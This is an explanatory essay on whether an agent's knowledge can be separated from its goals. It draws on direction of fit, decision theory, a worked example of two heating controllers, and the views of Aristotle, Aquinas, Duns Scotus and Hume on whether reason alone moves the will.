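# Direction of fit: belief, desire, and whether an agent's knowledge can be separated from its goals

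## What it means to separate an agent's knowledge from its goals

Philosophers use the term "direction of fit" for a difference between two kinds of mental state. Some states, such as beliefs, ought to match the world. If a woman thinks a shop is open when it is shut, she has made a mistake and should change her mind. For other states, such as desires, the world ought to match the state. If she wants the shop to be open when it is shut, she has made no mistake, and if anything should change, it is the shop's hours.

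The distinction bears on the old question of whether an agent's knowledge is separate from its goals. An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a machine. People naturally suppose that knowledge and goals are separate, so that two agents could agree about every fact and still work against each other. This view contains several claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

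### Belief, desire and action

A belief represents how things are and is mistaken if they are otherwise. Beliefs include ordinary ones, such as believing there is milk in the fridge after just seeing it there. A desire represents how things are to be, and if they are otherwise it is unsatisfied rather than false. One person can believe that the window is open while another wants it open, so a belief and a desire can have the same content and differ only in how they represent it. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands in this respect.

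Direction of fit is about which should change when a representation and the world disagree. A belief should change to match the world, so philosophers say it has a mind-to-world direction of fit. Desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit because the world should change to match it. In Elizabeth Anscombe's well-known example, a shopping list works like a desire. If butter is on the list but margarine is in the basket, the mistake is in the shopping. Philosophers disagree about how to explain the "should" in these claims.

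Philosophers also disagree about what a desire is. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps coming back to that thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that the desire is the tendency to act and the feelings are side effects. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, or of the way a thing can look good to someone. A crude version of the action theory equates wanting something with a tendency to bring it about, which would mean that a person with a stutter wants to stutter. The usual repair is to say that to desire something is to tend to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. On this version, desire can't be defined without mentioning belief, which is a first hint that the two may be hard to separate.

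The standard picture of action has three parts: a desire for an end, a belief about the means, and the act. A man walks to the fridge because he is thirsty and thinks there is a drink in it. He needs both the desire and the belief, because the belief alone would leave him on the sofa and the thirst alone would give him no reason to go to the fridge in particular. People also use beliefs and desires to predict what others will do. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she will be at the party, his friends will expect him to stay at home. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) turned this habit into an explicit method, which he called the intentional stance. The observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Most philosophers now hold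 that the belief and the desire cause the act, though a minority think they only make sense of it.

Thirsty people do sometimes stay on the sofa, because they want something else more. Desires come in strengths and beliefs in degrees of confidence, and decision theory puts numbers on both. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome; its zero and its unit are free choices, as with a temperature scale. The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *o*, of probability times utility:

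EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states the rule of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Some authors offer this as advice on how to choose, and classical economists have often used it to describe how people do choose.

Suppose a householder is going away for a winter weekend and wonders whether to leave the heating on. She gives a hard frost a probability of 0.1. With the heating on she pays for fuel whatever the weather, and she rates that outcome at 90. With it off she saves the fuel, which she rates at 100, unless the frost comes and bursts a pipe, which she rates at −50. Then:

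EU(on) = 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 90 = 90

EU(off) = 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50) = 85

She leaves the heating on. A milder forecast that lowered the probability of frost to 0.02 would raise EU(off) to 97, and she would switch it off. She would also switch it off if the forecast stayed the same but she minded a burst pipe much less, rating it at 40, because EU(off) would then be 94. P and U are separate terms in the formula, and either can change without the other. A neighbour who sees only that the house has gone cold cannot tell which one changed.

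### Two heating controllers

The thermostat is a common test case in this field because it is so simple. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) argued, partly to provoke, that it is legitimate to say a thermostat has beliefs, though nobody needs to say so to understand how it works. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a 2026 theory of agency in AI systems, denies that a thermostat is an agent because it "carries a setpoint and little else". The word "goal" avoids this dispute because it means the outcome a system steers towards, whether or not the system has desires in the human sense.

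Suppose two controllers have identical thermometers and heaters. The set-point controller stores the current reading, 18 degrees, and a set point, 21 degrees. It turns the heater on when the reading is below the set point and off otherwise. The table controller stores a list instead of a reading and a set point. The list gives temperatures in whole degrees, with "on" beside every entry up to 20 and "off" beside every entry from 21 upwards. The thermometer's reading selects an entry, which switches the heater on or off.

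A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) define this precisely as a description of how a system *would* behave given any sequence of inputs, including sequences it never receives. By that definition, the two controllers have the same policy, so they would behave identically in any winter.

The difference appears when someone changes the target temperature. To set the room to 19 degrees, the owner overwrites a single number in the set-point controller. In the table controller, she has to change the entries for 19 and 20 from "on" to "off", or twenty entries if the table lists tenths of a degree. No part of the table represents the target, which is implicit in where the entries switch from "on" to "off".

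If the thermometer develops a fault and reads two degrees too low, a room at 21 shows as 19. A technician can fix this in the set-point controller by adding 2 to the reading and leaving the set point unchanged. To get the same result from the table, he must change the entries for 19 and 20 from "on" to "off". The owner made the same changes when she wanted a cooler room, so the table doesn't show whether someone has corrected its information or lowered its target.

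Neither device has a world model, the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including as a result of its own actions. McCarthy remarked that a thermostat has no opinion even about whether the heat is on. The belief that switching on the heater warms the room belongs to the engineer who designed the wiring. *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper on how to tell agents from other systems, draws on this point to define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. An existing thermostat would not adapt if the effect of its heater changed, so it is not an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known of the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as one.

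### Four senses of separation

The claim that knowledge and goals are separate may mean, first, that belief and desire are different types of state, which we can call difference in kind. In the set-point controller, the reading and the set point are both numbers, perhaps stored in neighbouring cells of the same memory chip, but they have different roles. When the room's temperature differs from the reading, the thermometer overwrites the reading, whereas when the room is colder than the set point, the heater warms the room. The reading and the set point are therefore two kinds of state if we classify states by their role, but only one if we classify them by their make-up. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, raises a corresponding doubt about people, asking whether desire is an entirely different sort of state from belief, even granted that it has its own role in combination with belief.

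McCarthy left open whether even a thermostat has a goal as well as beliefs. On one of his descriptions, it can have three beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. On the other, it has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He wrote that it was "not clear which is better", adding only that anyone concerned with errors in the thermometer would want a belief about the actual temperature. On either description, the owner can turn the dial without directly changing the reading. So being able to adjust two parts separately does not show that they are different kinds of state.

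Free combination is the claim that any body of knowledge could go with any goal. It concerns which agents are possible, not how any particular agent is built. A thermostat that reads 18 degrees, for example, could have a set point of 5, 21 or 30. Table controllers as a class also satisfy the claim, because someone could write a suitable table for any target temperature, even though the target is awkward to change once the table is written. Someone who denies free combination for people might hold, for instance, that nobody could fully understand another person's pain and remain indifferent to it.

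Even if knowledge and goals are different kinds of state, an agent may not be able to combine any knowledge with any goal. Suppose a set-point controller has a clock that lowers the set point to 16 degrees between midnight and six. The temperature reading and the set point still have separate functions, but the set point is never 21 degrees when the clock reads three in the morning. A defender of free combination can reply that the controller's real goal is the whole rule, 21 degrees by day and 16 by night, and that the manufacturer could have chosen another rule. This reply is fair, but it makes the claim depend on first deciding which of an agent's aims are basic and which it derives from what it knows.

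Independent change means that a particular system's goal can change while its knowledge stays intact, and vice versa. The set-point controller meets this condition. The table controller fails it, or at best meets it clumsily, because the table has to be rewritten in the same way for a new target as for a new thermometer. Whether a system meets the condition also depends on how it is described. McCarthy observed that altering one component while leaving the others unchanged presupposes a description that divides the system into components that can vary separately, and he thought such divisions usually exist only in approximate models of the world. Two numbers on a circuit diagram are separate by design, but a theory of persons has to justify dividing a person into beliefs and desires, and McCarthy allowed that beliefs and goals may need to be defined jointly.

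Recoverability, finally, means that an observer can tell from behaviour which part is belief and which is desire. Suppose a visitor finds a room that a set-point controller keeps at 23 degrees. The set point may be 23 and the thermometer accurate, or the set point may be 21 and the thermometer two degrees low. If *t* is the true temperature, *e* the amount by which the thermometer reads low and *g* the set point, the heater comes on when *t* − *e* < *g*, or equivalently when *t* < *g* + *e*. Only the sum *g* + *e* affects the heater, so no record of its switching, however long, can show how much of the sum is goal and how much is error. The set-point controller therefore has independent change without recoverability. The table controller can have recoverability without independent change. A visitor who knows that its thermometer is accurate can work out from its behaviour that its target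 is 21, although no single part holds that target.

How far this problem extends depends on which interpretations we accept. McGregor and colleagues proved that every system with inputs and outputs can be described as an agent trying to reach a goal in an environment it believes itself to be in. The description may be trivial, and a system generally has many. In their framework, the goal and the supposed environment are assigned together and are hard to separate. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, likewise let the observer decide what a thermostat is for, such as keeping a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Another observer may attribute different norms and beliefs to the same device.

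Dennett was more hopeful about complex agents. He pointed out that the mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If the thermostat could also see shivering occupants, knew some geography and had to buy its own fuel, fewer interpretations would fit. For human beings, he thought, the remaining rivals hardly matter in practice. McCarthy compared the problem to a cryptogram, which almost never has two solutions unless it is very short. These views conflict less than they seem to with the theorem of McGregor and colleagues, which covers every interpretation consistent with the behaviour, however contrived. McCarthy and Dennett count only interpretations that are economical or that predict well. An observer who relies on economy needs a reason to think that the simplest account of an agent is also the true one.

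### Whether knowledge alone can move an agent

According to the Humean theory of motivation, every motivated action needs a desire as well as a belief, and no belief supplies the desire by itself. Opponents reply that a parent's judgment that it is good to go to a school meeting may be enough to make her go. The dispute is partly about words. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* points out that philosophers often use "desire" for any state that motivates, which makes the Humean theory nearly true by definition. The theory is a substantial claim only if "desire" means something narrower, so that the parent's judgment could motivate her without being a desire.

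An opponent of the Humean theory can accept difference in kind, agreeing that beliefs and desires are different types of state, but hold that some beliefs motivate action without the help of a desire. She can also accept free combination, unless she thinks that such a belief motivates everyone who holds it. If it motivates only dutiful people, agents with the same knowledge can still have different goals. A Humean can doubt free combination. For example, human biology might ensure that everyone who knows what fire does also wants to keep a hand out of it, even though the knowledge didn't produce the desire.

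The controllers do not settle the question either. In the set-point controller, a reading of 18 has no effect on the heater until the device compares it with the set point, much as a Humean would expect. In the table controller, the reading leads directly to "on". One observer will conclude that information is producing action without a goal, and another will reply that the goal is contained in how the table's entries are arranged.

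## Aristotle and Aquinas on thought that considers and thought that directs action

The question of whether knowledge alone can move an agent goes back at least to the fourth century BC, when Aristotle asked in *On the Soul* what makes an animal go from one place to another. He ruled out the power of nutrition, because plants have it and stay where they are, and perception, because many animals perceive but stay in one spot all their lives. That left mind and appetite. The English translation uses "appetite" for every sort of wanting, including the reasoned kind it calls "wish", so the word means roughly what philosophers now call desire.

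### The idle doctor, the weak-willed and the self-controlled

Much thinking has no bearing on action. Aristotle called it speculative, meaning that it aims only at truth, and someone who thinks about triangles in this way reaches no conclusion about what to pursue or avoid. Even thinking about something that matters for action may not lead to any. People often think of terrifying things without telling themselves to be afraid. And even when a man tells himself to avoid something, he may pursue it because he wants it, as when he decides to stop drinking and then pours another glass. Aristotle also noted that a doctor can have medical knowledge without healing anyone. He concluded that acting on knowledge requires something besides the knowledge itself.

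Appetite does not fully explain movement either. Another man may want the glass just as badly but follow his mind and leave it on the table.

The doctor's case is weaker than it looks, because he may only lack further knowledge, such as that this patient needs him now. The weak-willed drinker's case avoids this objection, since he has already judged that he should stop. But it shows only that such a judgment sometimes fails to move people. The self-controlled man's judgment seems to have moved him against his appetite.

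Aristotle held that the self-controlled man who leaves the glass acts on one appetite against another. Practical mind calculates the means to an end, and the object of appetite sets it going. A man who wants to be healthy, for example, reasons back from health to what would produce it, and starts to act where his reasoning stops. Practical thought therefore helps to produce movement, but "mind is never found producing movement without appetite". Someone who acts on calculation also acts from wish, which is a form of appetite, though appetite can also move people against their calculations. Aristotle thought that conflicts between appetites arise only in creatures with a sense of time. Thinking about what is to come leads them to hold back, while the pleasant thing close at hand seems good without qualification to anyone who fails to look further ahead.

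If "wish" just means whatever moves people when they follow reason, Aristotle's answer is true by definition. The Humean theory has the same problem when "desire" is used broadly. Aristotle also said, while criticising thinkers who divided the soul into parts, that wish belongs to the part that calculates. On that view, the appetite a person needs to follow reason may itself come from reasoning.

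Thought also plays a part at the start of the process. Aristotle distinguished unmoved movers, which cause movement without being moved, from moved movers, which cause movement only because something else has moved them. The good that an animal can achieve by acting, whether real or only apparent, is an unmoved mover, and it moves the animal when the animal perceives, imagines or thinks of it. Appetite is a moved mover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) argues that, strictly, the first mover is the animal's awareness of the object, not the object itself. In the simplest case, an animal perceives food, finds it pleasant because it suits the animal's nature, and so desires it. The desire has a bodily side, a heating around the heart, which sets the limbs in motion. On this reading, some perceptions bring a desire with them, though the desire still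 comes between the perception and the movement.

### A syllogism that ends in an action

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle repeated that intellect moves nothing unless it is directed to an end. *The Intellectual Virtues*, the sixth book, pairs affirmation and denial in thought with pursuit and avoidance in desire. Speculative thought succeeds when it reaches truth and fails when it falls into error. Practical thought must reach what one translation calls "truth in agreement with right desire". A burglar's reasoning about how to open a safe could be correct and still fall short of this, because the desire it serves is wrong.

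For Aristotle, choice is the origin of action and requires both desire and reasoning about means. He called it "either desiderative reason or ratiocinative desire" and did not say which description is better. If a choice is a single state that both descriptions fit equally well, belief and desire may differ in kind as ingredients of a choice but no longer be distinct within it.

The fullest picture of how the ingredients combine comes from *On the Motion of Animals*, a short treatise that many scholars once thought Aristotle had not written. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, work from 1912 onwards put its authenticity beyond doubt. An ordinary syllogism has two premises and a conclusion that someone accepts as true. In a practical syllogism the conclusion is an action. Aristotle's example of the coat has two stages:

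I need a covering, and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat.

What I need I ought to make, and I need a coat, so I make a coat.

The maker then works backwards from the coat. If making a coat first requires B, and B requires A, he begins with A. The action follows provided that nothing prevents it. Aristotle wrote that the premises of action are of two kinds, "of the good and of the possible", and that people pass over the obvious ones. A man who thinks that walking is good for human beings does not stop to consider the premise that he is a human being.

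It is unclear where desire enters the coat example. Its premises concern what someone needs and ought to make, and a person could apparently believe both without wanting a coat. A shorter example in the same chapter separates desire from belief more clearly. Appetite supplies the premise "I want to drink", perception or thought supplies "this is drink", and the man drinks at once. Here a desire and a belief produce the action together, as the Humean theory requires. Aristotle then calls desire the last cause of movement in every case, but adds that it arises after perception, imagination or thought. The coat-maker's desire could therefore be a result of his reasoning instead of one of its starting points, and the passage is consistent with either reading.

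Aristotle also accepts a difference in kind only with qualifications. In *On the Soul*, he wrote that the faculty of appetite is not a different faculty from perception, "but their being is different". They differ in role or definition more than as separate parts, though elsewhere in the work he lists the appetitive part as a power of its own. He grants free combination for knowledge such as medicine, since of two doctors with the same training, one may treat the sick and the other leave them alone. He also grants independent change, since an idle doctor can begin healing without learning more medicine. Finding something pleasant allows neither, because it already includes a pull towards the thing. He does not discuss recoverability, although his example of the doctor raises the problem, since someone who never treats anyone may be ignorant of medicine or merely unwilling to practise it.

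### One intellect with two ends

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, adopted the division between speculative and practical thought. In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether the speculative and practical intellects are distinct powers?*, he considers the objection that they must be, because the speculative intellect only grasps things while the practical intellect moves people, and because the speculative intellect is concerned with truth and the practical intellect with good.

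Aquinas replied that there is one intellect with two ends, and he argued for this by comparing intellect with sight. The objects of sight are coloured things. A coloured thing may be a man, and it may be large or small, but these facts are accidental to it as something coloured, so nobody needs one power of sight for large things and another for small. In the same way, it is "accidental" to a thing the intellect apprehends whether the thinker directs it to operation, that is, to making or doing something. "Accidental" here means that the direction is no part of what makes the thing an object of intellect, not that it happens by chance. A student who reads that a certain herb lowers fever grasps the same truth whether she wants to treat a patient or pass an examination.

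For Aquinas, the practical intellect knows truth just as the speculative intellect does, but it also directs that truth to action. It moves people by pointing them towards an action, not by carrying the action out. The division between speculative and practical knowledge is different from the modern one between belief and desire. Aquinas holds that both sorts of knowledge are the same in kind and belong to the intellect, whereas rational desire belongs to the will, which differs in kind from knowledge.

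Aquinas gave a more detailed account in the article *Whether God has a speculative knowledge of things?*, where he said that knowledge can be speculative in its object, its manner or its end. It is speculative in its object when the knower cannot make or do the thing known. Human knowledge of nature and of God is like this, and he called it merely speculative.

A builder can make a house, so his knowledge of houses passes the first test: it is practical in its object. But he may think about houses by defining them, dividing them into kinds and considering what belongs to a house in general. Aquinas calls this speculative in manner, because making a house means putting a form into matter, and the builder is instead analysing the form. The builder may also work out how to make a house, from the foundations up, only in order to know. His knowledge is then practical in object and manner but speculative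 in its end. Aquinas classes both cases as partly speculative and partly practical. The builder's knowledge becomes wholly practical when he directs it towards actual building.

The builder who studies houses only to know about them is good evidence that an agent's goals and knowledge can change independently. If he accepts a commission, his end changes, but he need not revise anything he knows about laying foundations. His new goal will probably lead him to learn more, such as the price of timber, but this leaves what he already knew unchanged.

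### The house between two kinds of knowledge

A builder's knowledge also differs from a visitor's in how it relates to the finished house. The difference matters to Aquinas because he holds that God's knowledge is the cause of things. In *Of God's Knowledge*, the part of the *Summa* where the builder example appears, he considers an objection drawn from Aristotle. The objection is that knowledge cannot cause the thing known, because the thing comes before the knowledge and is its "measure", the standard that the knowledge has to meet.

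Aquinas answered that this is true of human knowledge of nature but not of a maker's knowledge of what he makes. A house stands midway between its builder's knowledge and the knowledge of someone who learns about it by looking. Suppose the builder planned four windows and his workmen put in three. A visitor who thinks there are four is mistaken because her belief doesn't match the house, whereas the missing window is a fault in the house because the house doesn't match the plan. Aquinas thought natural things have a similar middle position, since God's knowledge is the measure of them and they are the measure of our knowledge.

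The example anticipates direction of fit, but the house has to match what the builder knows, not what he wants. His plan also includes ordinary beliefs. If he thinks a beam will carry the roof and it cracks, the mistake is in his belief, not in the beam. So a maker's knowledge sets the standard for what he makes only within the limits of his materials. Anscombe later drew on Aquinas's idea of knowledge as a cause in her account of intention.

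Aquinas held that knowledge comes from the things known only "in so far as it is human". He thought that God also has speculative knowledge but does not get it from things. He therefore rejected the definition of speculative knowledge as knowledge that we take from things.

For Aquinas, the form of a house in a builder's mind causes a house only when his will adds an inclination to make one. His reason, again from Aristotle, is that "the same knowledge relates to opposites". A doctor who knows what cures a fever also knows what would make it worse, so her knowledge alone cannot explain why she does one and not the other, and appetite has to determine which she does. Aquinas applied the point to God too, whose knowledge causes things only when joined to his will. Aristotle had observed, in the case of the idle doctor, that people with knowledge sometimes do nothing. Aquinas goes further by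 explaining why knowledge of this sort could not determine a particular result.

### How intellect and will move each other

The will also depends on the intellect. In *Whether the will moves the intellect?*, Aquinas said that each moves the other. The intellect moves the will as an end does, by presenting something good for the will to pursue. The will moves the intellect as an agent does, by setting it to work, as a king who aims at the good of a whole kingdom directs governors who each rule a single city. For example, a woman decides to learn geometry because she has understood that it is worth knowing, and her decision then puts her intellect to work on the proofs.

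This threatens a regress. If she can will only what she has understood, and must will to understand, then each act of understanding needs an earlier act of will, which needs an earlier act of understanding, and so on forever. Aquinas stopped the regress by holding that some apprehensions need no prior act of will, although every act of will needs a prior apprehension. He traced the beginning of human understanding to God, but the rest of his answer does not need that step, because people plainly notice things they never decided to notice.

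A later article, *Whether the will is moved by the intellect?*, distinguishes whether a power acts from what it acts upon. Sight may be at work or idle, and when at work it may see white or black. The will determines whether the other powers act, and the intellect gives the will its object. Augustine had remarked that the intellect flies ahead while desire follows sluggishly or not at all. Aquinas replied that this proves only that the intellect does not move the will by necessity. He also denied that truth as such can move the will. The will is moved only when a person apprehends a thing as good or desirable, just as an image affects an animal only when the animal senses that the thing is useful or harmful.

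For Aquinas, then, a judgment that something is good can prompt the will, whereas Hume later denied that reason could do this by itself. But their views are not directly opposed, because Aquinas holds that the judgment acts on a will that already has good in general as its object. A Humean could call that existing inclination a desire and say that the judgment only identifies a way to satisfy it. A follower of Aquinas would answer that an inclination towards whatever is good has no particular aim until the intellect supplies one, so the intellect does far more than find means.

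The inclination also limits free combination. The same medical knowledge can serve a healer or a poisoner, but Aquinas leaves no room for an agent who pursues something without seeing any good in it. The inclination limits independent change too. The builder's purpose can change while his knowledge of building stays the same, but his will can also change when he changes his mind about what is good. Aquinas does not discuss recoverability, and it is hard in his own example, because a builder planning a house and a builder only studying how to make one may behave alike until one of them starts building.

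### Duns Scotus and the workman who does not intend to work

John Duns Scotus, a generation younger than Aquinas, rejected the view that an end is what makes knowledge practical. He discussed it in the prologue to the *Ordinatio*, a version of his Oxford lectures that he prepared for publication (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *John Duns Scotus*), while asking whether theology is a practical science. Since everyone agreed that practical knowledge in some way extends to action, he began by defining action. It has to meet three conditions: it is an act of some power other than the intellect, it comes after understanding in the order of nature, and it must conform to right understanding in order to be right. Without the first condition, logic would be practical, because it directs reasoning. The second excludes digestion and bare sensation.

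Duns Scotus concluded that only acts of the will, and acts that the will commands other powers to perform, are actions in this sense, with the act of will coming first. He gave the example of a man who has no money but imagines having some and chooses to give it away generously if he ever does. This choice is already a complete action, and by choosing like this often enough the man could become generous. Scotus admitted that this seldom happens, because people only weakly will what they think is impossible. The case also poses a problem for inferring goals from behaviour, since by this definition the man has acted without doing anything an observer could see.

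Duns Scotus held that whether an action follows from a piece of knowledge is "altogether accidental" to the knowledge. If it were essential, the same knowledge would be practical when someone acted on it and speculative when no one did, and a workman with no intention of working would have no practical knowledge of his trade. His opponents accepted this, and said that knowledge need only be suited to guide action towards an end to be practical. Duns Scotus replied that the end can't be what makes it suited, because an end can cause something only when someone loves and desires it, and the workman's knowledge is suited to guide work whether or not anyone desires the result. The suitability must therefore come from what the workman knows. On his view, knowledge is practical when it settles what the right action would be, and it can exist in the intellect "however the will is disposed", even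 if no will accompanied the intellect.

Scotus's view differs from Aquinas's partly in terminology. Both hold that a builder who studies only to know can have the same information as a builder at work. Aquinas calls the student's knowledge partly speculative because of his end, while Scotus's argument makes it as practical as the working builder's. But Scotus's distinction also matters for free combination, because he holds that a necessary truth about how to act depends on the will no more than a speculative truth does. An agent could then know what it would be right to do, and not just which means lead to which results, without having any goal.

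Duns Scotus made an exception for truths about right action that a will has established. He held that it is necessarily right to love God, and that anyone can know this before willing anything. But he thought it only contingently right to worship God in the sacrifice of the altar, because God's will made it right, and it was not right in Old Testament times. A human being can know this truth before choosing to worship, but God's knowledge of it could not come before God's willing it.

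Duns Scotus also held that desire does not follow automatically from knowledge. Delight follows naturally on an activity that goes well, but he wrote that to love or desire a known object "is free" and can go right or wrong. He accepts that knowing and willing differ in kind, but not that practical and speculative knowledge do, and he compares these two to the odd and even numbers within the single class of number. He goes further than Aristotle or Aquinas on free combination and independent change, but in one direction only, because the will still needs the intellect to show it an object. The example of the workman shows that a man can know his trade without intending to practise it. It does not by itself prove that the will is free in Scotus's sense, because the same would be true if some other cause, such as the man's upbringing or a bad back, had fixed what he intends.

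## Hume's arguments that reason alone never moves the will

Duns Scotus's workman knows his trade without intending to practise it, so his knowledge alone does not put him to work. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a far more general claim in "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He set out to prove that reason alone can never be a motive to any act of will, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He was attacking the familiar picture of a person whose reason and passions struggle for control, and who is virtuous when reason wins. Mattey, in a commentary named after Hume's section, traces this picture back at least to Plato's *Republic*.

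Hume's "passions" include emotions, feelings and desires, from rage to a mild desire for fruit. He used "reason" to mean only the discovery of truth or falsehood. Aristotle had already held that thought never produces movement without appetite, but he thought the calculating part of the soul had its own appetite, which he called wish, whereas Hume thought reason had none.

### The argument from indifference

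Hume's first argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or traces causes and effects.
2. Comparing ideas affects what people do only by helping them to judge causes and effects.
3. Learning that one thing causes another does not move someone who is indifferent to both.
4. What ends the indifference is the prospect of pain or pleasure, not the discovery of the causal connection.
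5. So reason alone never produces an action or an act of will.

Hume supported the second premise with the example of a merchant who adds up an account because he wants to know what single payment would have the same effect as paying for each item. To illustrate the next two premises, suppose a man who dreads toothache learns that sugar rots teeth and begins to avoid sweets. His aversion started with the prospect of pain, and reasoning only extended it to the cause. If he cared about neither teeth nor sweets, he would not care about the connection.

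Hume inferred that reason cannot restrain a passion either. He argued that only a contrary impulse can do that, and that anything able to supply one could also move the will by itself. Locke had thought that people can suspend a present uneasiness when they realise that relieving it would lead to something worse. Hume denied that reason could "keep the mind in suspence a moment". He concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The "ought" is odd in an argument about what reason can do, and Mattey suggests it may mean only that people ought to regard reason as a slave.

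The argument is weakest in the step from its third premise to its conclusion. The third premise concerns beliefs that connect one thing with another, but people also learn other kinds of facts. A traveller who hears that an unfamiliar fruit is delicious may start to want one. Hume accepted cases like this in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, where he allowed that reason can excite a passion by informing someone that a suitable object for it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* adds that an earlier section seems to state plainly that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause motivating passions. *The Passions of David Hume* cites the same section as allowing that mere ideas sometimes motivate.

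So Hume agreed that learning a fact can create a new desire. He could reply that the traveller already wanted pleasure in general, and that the news only gave this desire an object, since he counted a "general appetite to good" among the passions. But he also wrote that a desire arises from the prospect of pleasure, which suggests that no earlier desire is necessary. The traveller must be capable of enjoying fruit, but that capacity is not itself a desire.

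Another possible reply is that "reason" means the process of reasoning, not the beliefs it produces. The claim would then be that no reasoning has a desire or an action as its logical conclusion. This is more plausible, but it allows a belief, once formed, to cause a desire where there was none. The modern Humean theory of motivation rules this out, so the claim is not enough to support it.

On Hume's theory of causation, people discover only by experience what causes what, so he could not rule out in advance that some belief causes a desire. His conclusion that reason alone never moves the will therefore has to be a generalisation about human beings. It fits many cases. For example, a woman who learns that the wells in a distant town are poisoned and sends money presumably already minded people falling ill. But if the only evidence that she minded is that she sent the money, the case does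 not support Hume over someone who thinks the news was enough to move her.

### Passions as original existences

Hume then argued from the nature of passions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Representation Argument:

1. A state can contradict truth or reason only if it represents something and disagrees with what it represents.
2. A passion is an "original existence" and represents nothing.
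3. So a passion cannot contradict truth or reason.

Hume wrote that being angry no more involved a reference to another object than being thirsty, sick or more than five feet tall. He concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger a slight discomfort, or even to prefer what one admits is the lesser good for oneself.

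These examples only partly support free combination. Hume argued that no fact would show such a preference to be mistaken. Someone could agree with him and still think that human nature prevents anyone who understands what the end of the world would involve from preferring it to a scratch.

The second premise seems too strong. A farmer's desire for rain is surely about rain, and it differs from a desire for snow. Anger, unlike being five feet tall, is usually directed at someone. Hume himself treated some passions as having objects. Schmitter (2009), in *Making an object of yourself*, quotes his statement that pride and humility have the same object, the self. If "represents nothing" means "is about nothing", the premise is false and conflicts with what he wrote elsewhere.

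Hume may have meant something narrower, because he understood representing as copying. An idea of rain copies earlier experiences of rain, whereas a desire copies nothing. *The Myth of Original Existence* points out that he never says that passions contain no ideas that give them objects. Perhaps the farmer has a feeling together with an idea, and only the idea represents rain. This saves the premise, but it doesn't explain what makes the feeling a desire *for* rain. A neighbour who dreads rain has the same idea, and the farmer might have an unrelated feeling while thinking about rain.

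The copying theory also causes problems for Hume's account of belief. Mattey points out that in Hume's system, ideas strictly speaking copy impressions, not objects, and sense impressions are original existences just as passions are. If the sight of a wet field represents the field without copying it, then a state can be an original existence and still represent something.

Even if the Representation Argument succeeds, it shows only that a passion cannot be false, not that reason cannot cause or remove one. That further conclusion would follow only if reason affected passions solely by agreeing with them or contradicting them. When the traveller learns that the fruit is bitter, he stops wanting it, although his new belief does not contradict his desire. Hume claimed only that reason cannot "immediately" produce or prevent an action "by contradicting or approving of it", which leaves this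 indirect route open.

### Giving desires a content

Later Humeans generally dropped the claim that desires represent nothing. On their view, the farmer's desire can have the same content as a forecaster's belief that it will rain, and the two differ in direction of fit. With this difference in place of Hume's second premise, the argument becomes:

1. A state can contradict the truth only if it is at fault when the world differs from its content.
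2. A desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit, so it is not at fault when the world differs from its content.
3. So a desire cannot contradict the truth.

This version keeps Hume's conclusion without comparing desire to height. It also supports the view that belief and desire differ in kind, without requiring every desire to be a feeling.

Giving desires contents creates problems for Humeans. Hume could say that a passion is never false because it contains nothing to compare with the world. If desires have contents, those contents can be compared with the world, and a Humean has to explain why a mismatch is a fault in a belief but not in a desire. Contents can also conflict. If the farmer wants rain on Saturday for his barley and a dry Saturday for his daughter's wedding, he cannot get both, and someone might reasonably ask whether he should revise one of these desires. On Hume's original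 account, the two passions only push against each other. The new version also does not show that beliefs cannot produce desires, since a belief may still cause a state that cannot be false.

### Mistaken passions and calm passions

Hume accepted that people can loosely call a passion unreasonable in two cases. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a child fears a ghost, or the person acting on it may choose means that will not achieve his end. In both cases, Hume said, the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion. He wrote that if someone convinced him that a fruit he longed for tasted bad, his longing would cease "without any opposition".

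This concession limits how far desires can change independently of beliefs. Many desires depend on beliefs, so a person who gives up the belief cannot expect the desire to stay the same. Independent change is more plausible for desires that do not depend on such beliefs, like the wish to avoid pain.

Hume was probably too confident that passions yield as soon as we see that the beliefs behind them are false. A passenger may accept that flying is safer than driving and still be terrified during take-off. Hume could reply that her fear never rested on a belief about safety, or that she has not fully accepted the statistics. We may not be able to tell from her behaviour which explanation is right.

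Interpreters also disagree about whether Hume thought reason requires people to take the means to their ends. Suppose a man wants to catch a train and knows he must leave now, but stays in his chair, though no other desire keeps him there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some interpreters think Hume would call this contrary to reason, while others think he recognised no rational requirements on action at all. Hume never said which view he held, but the Representation Argument favours the second, sceptical reading, because it implies that no action can contradict reason.

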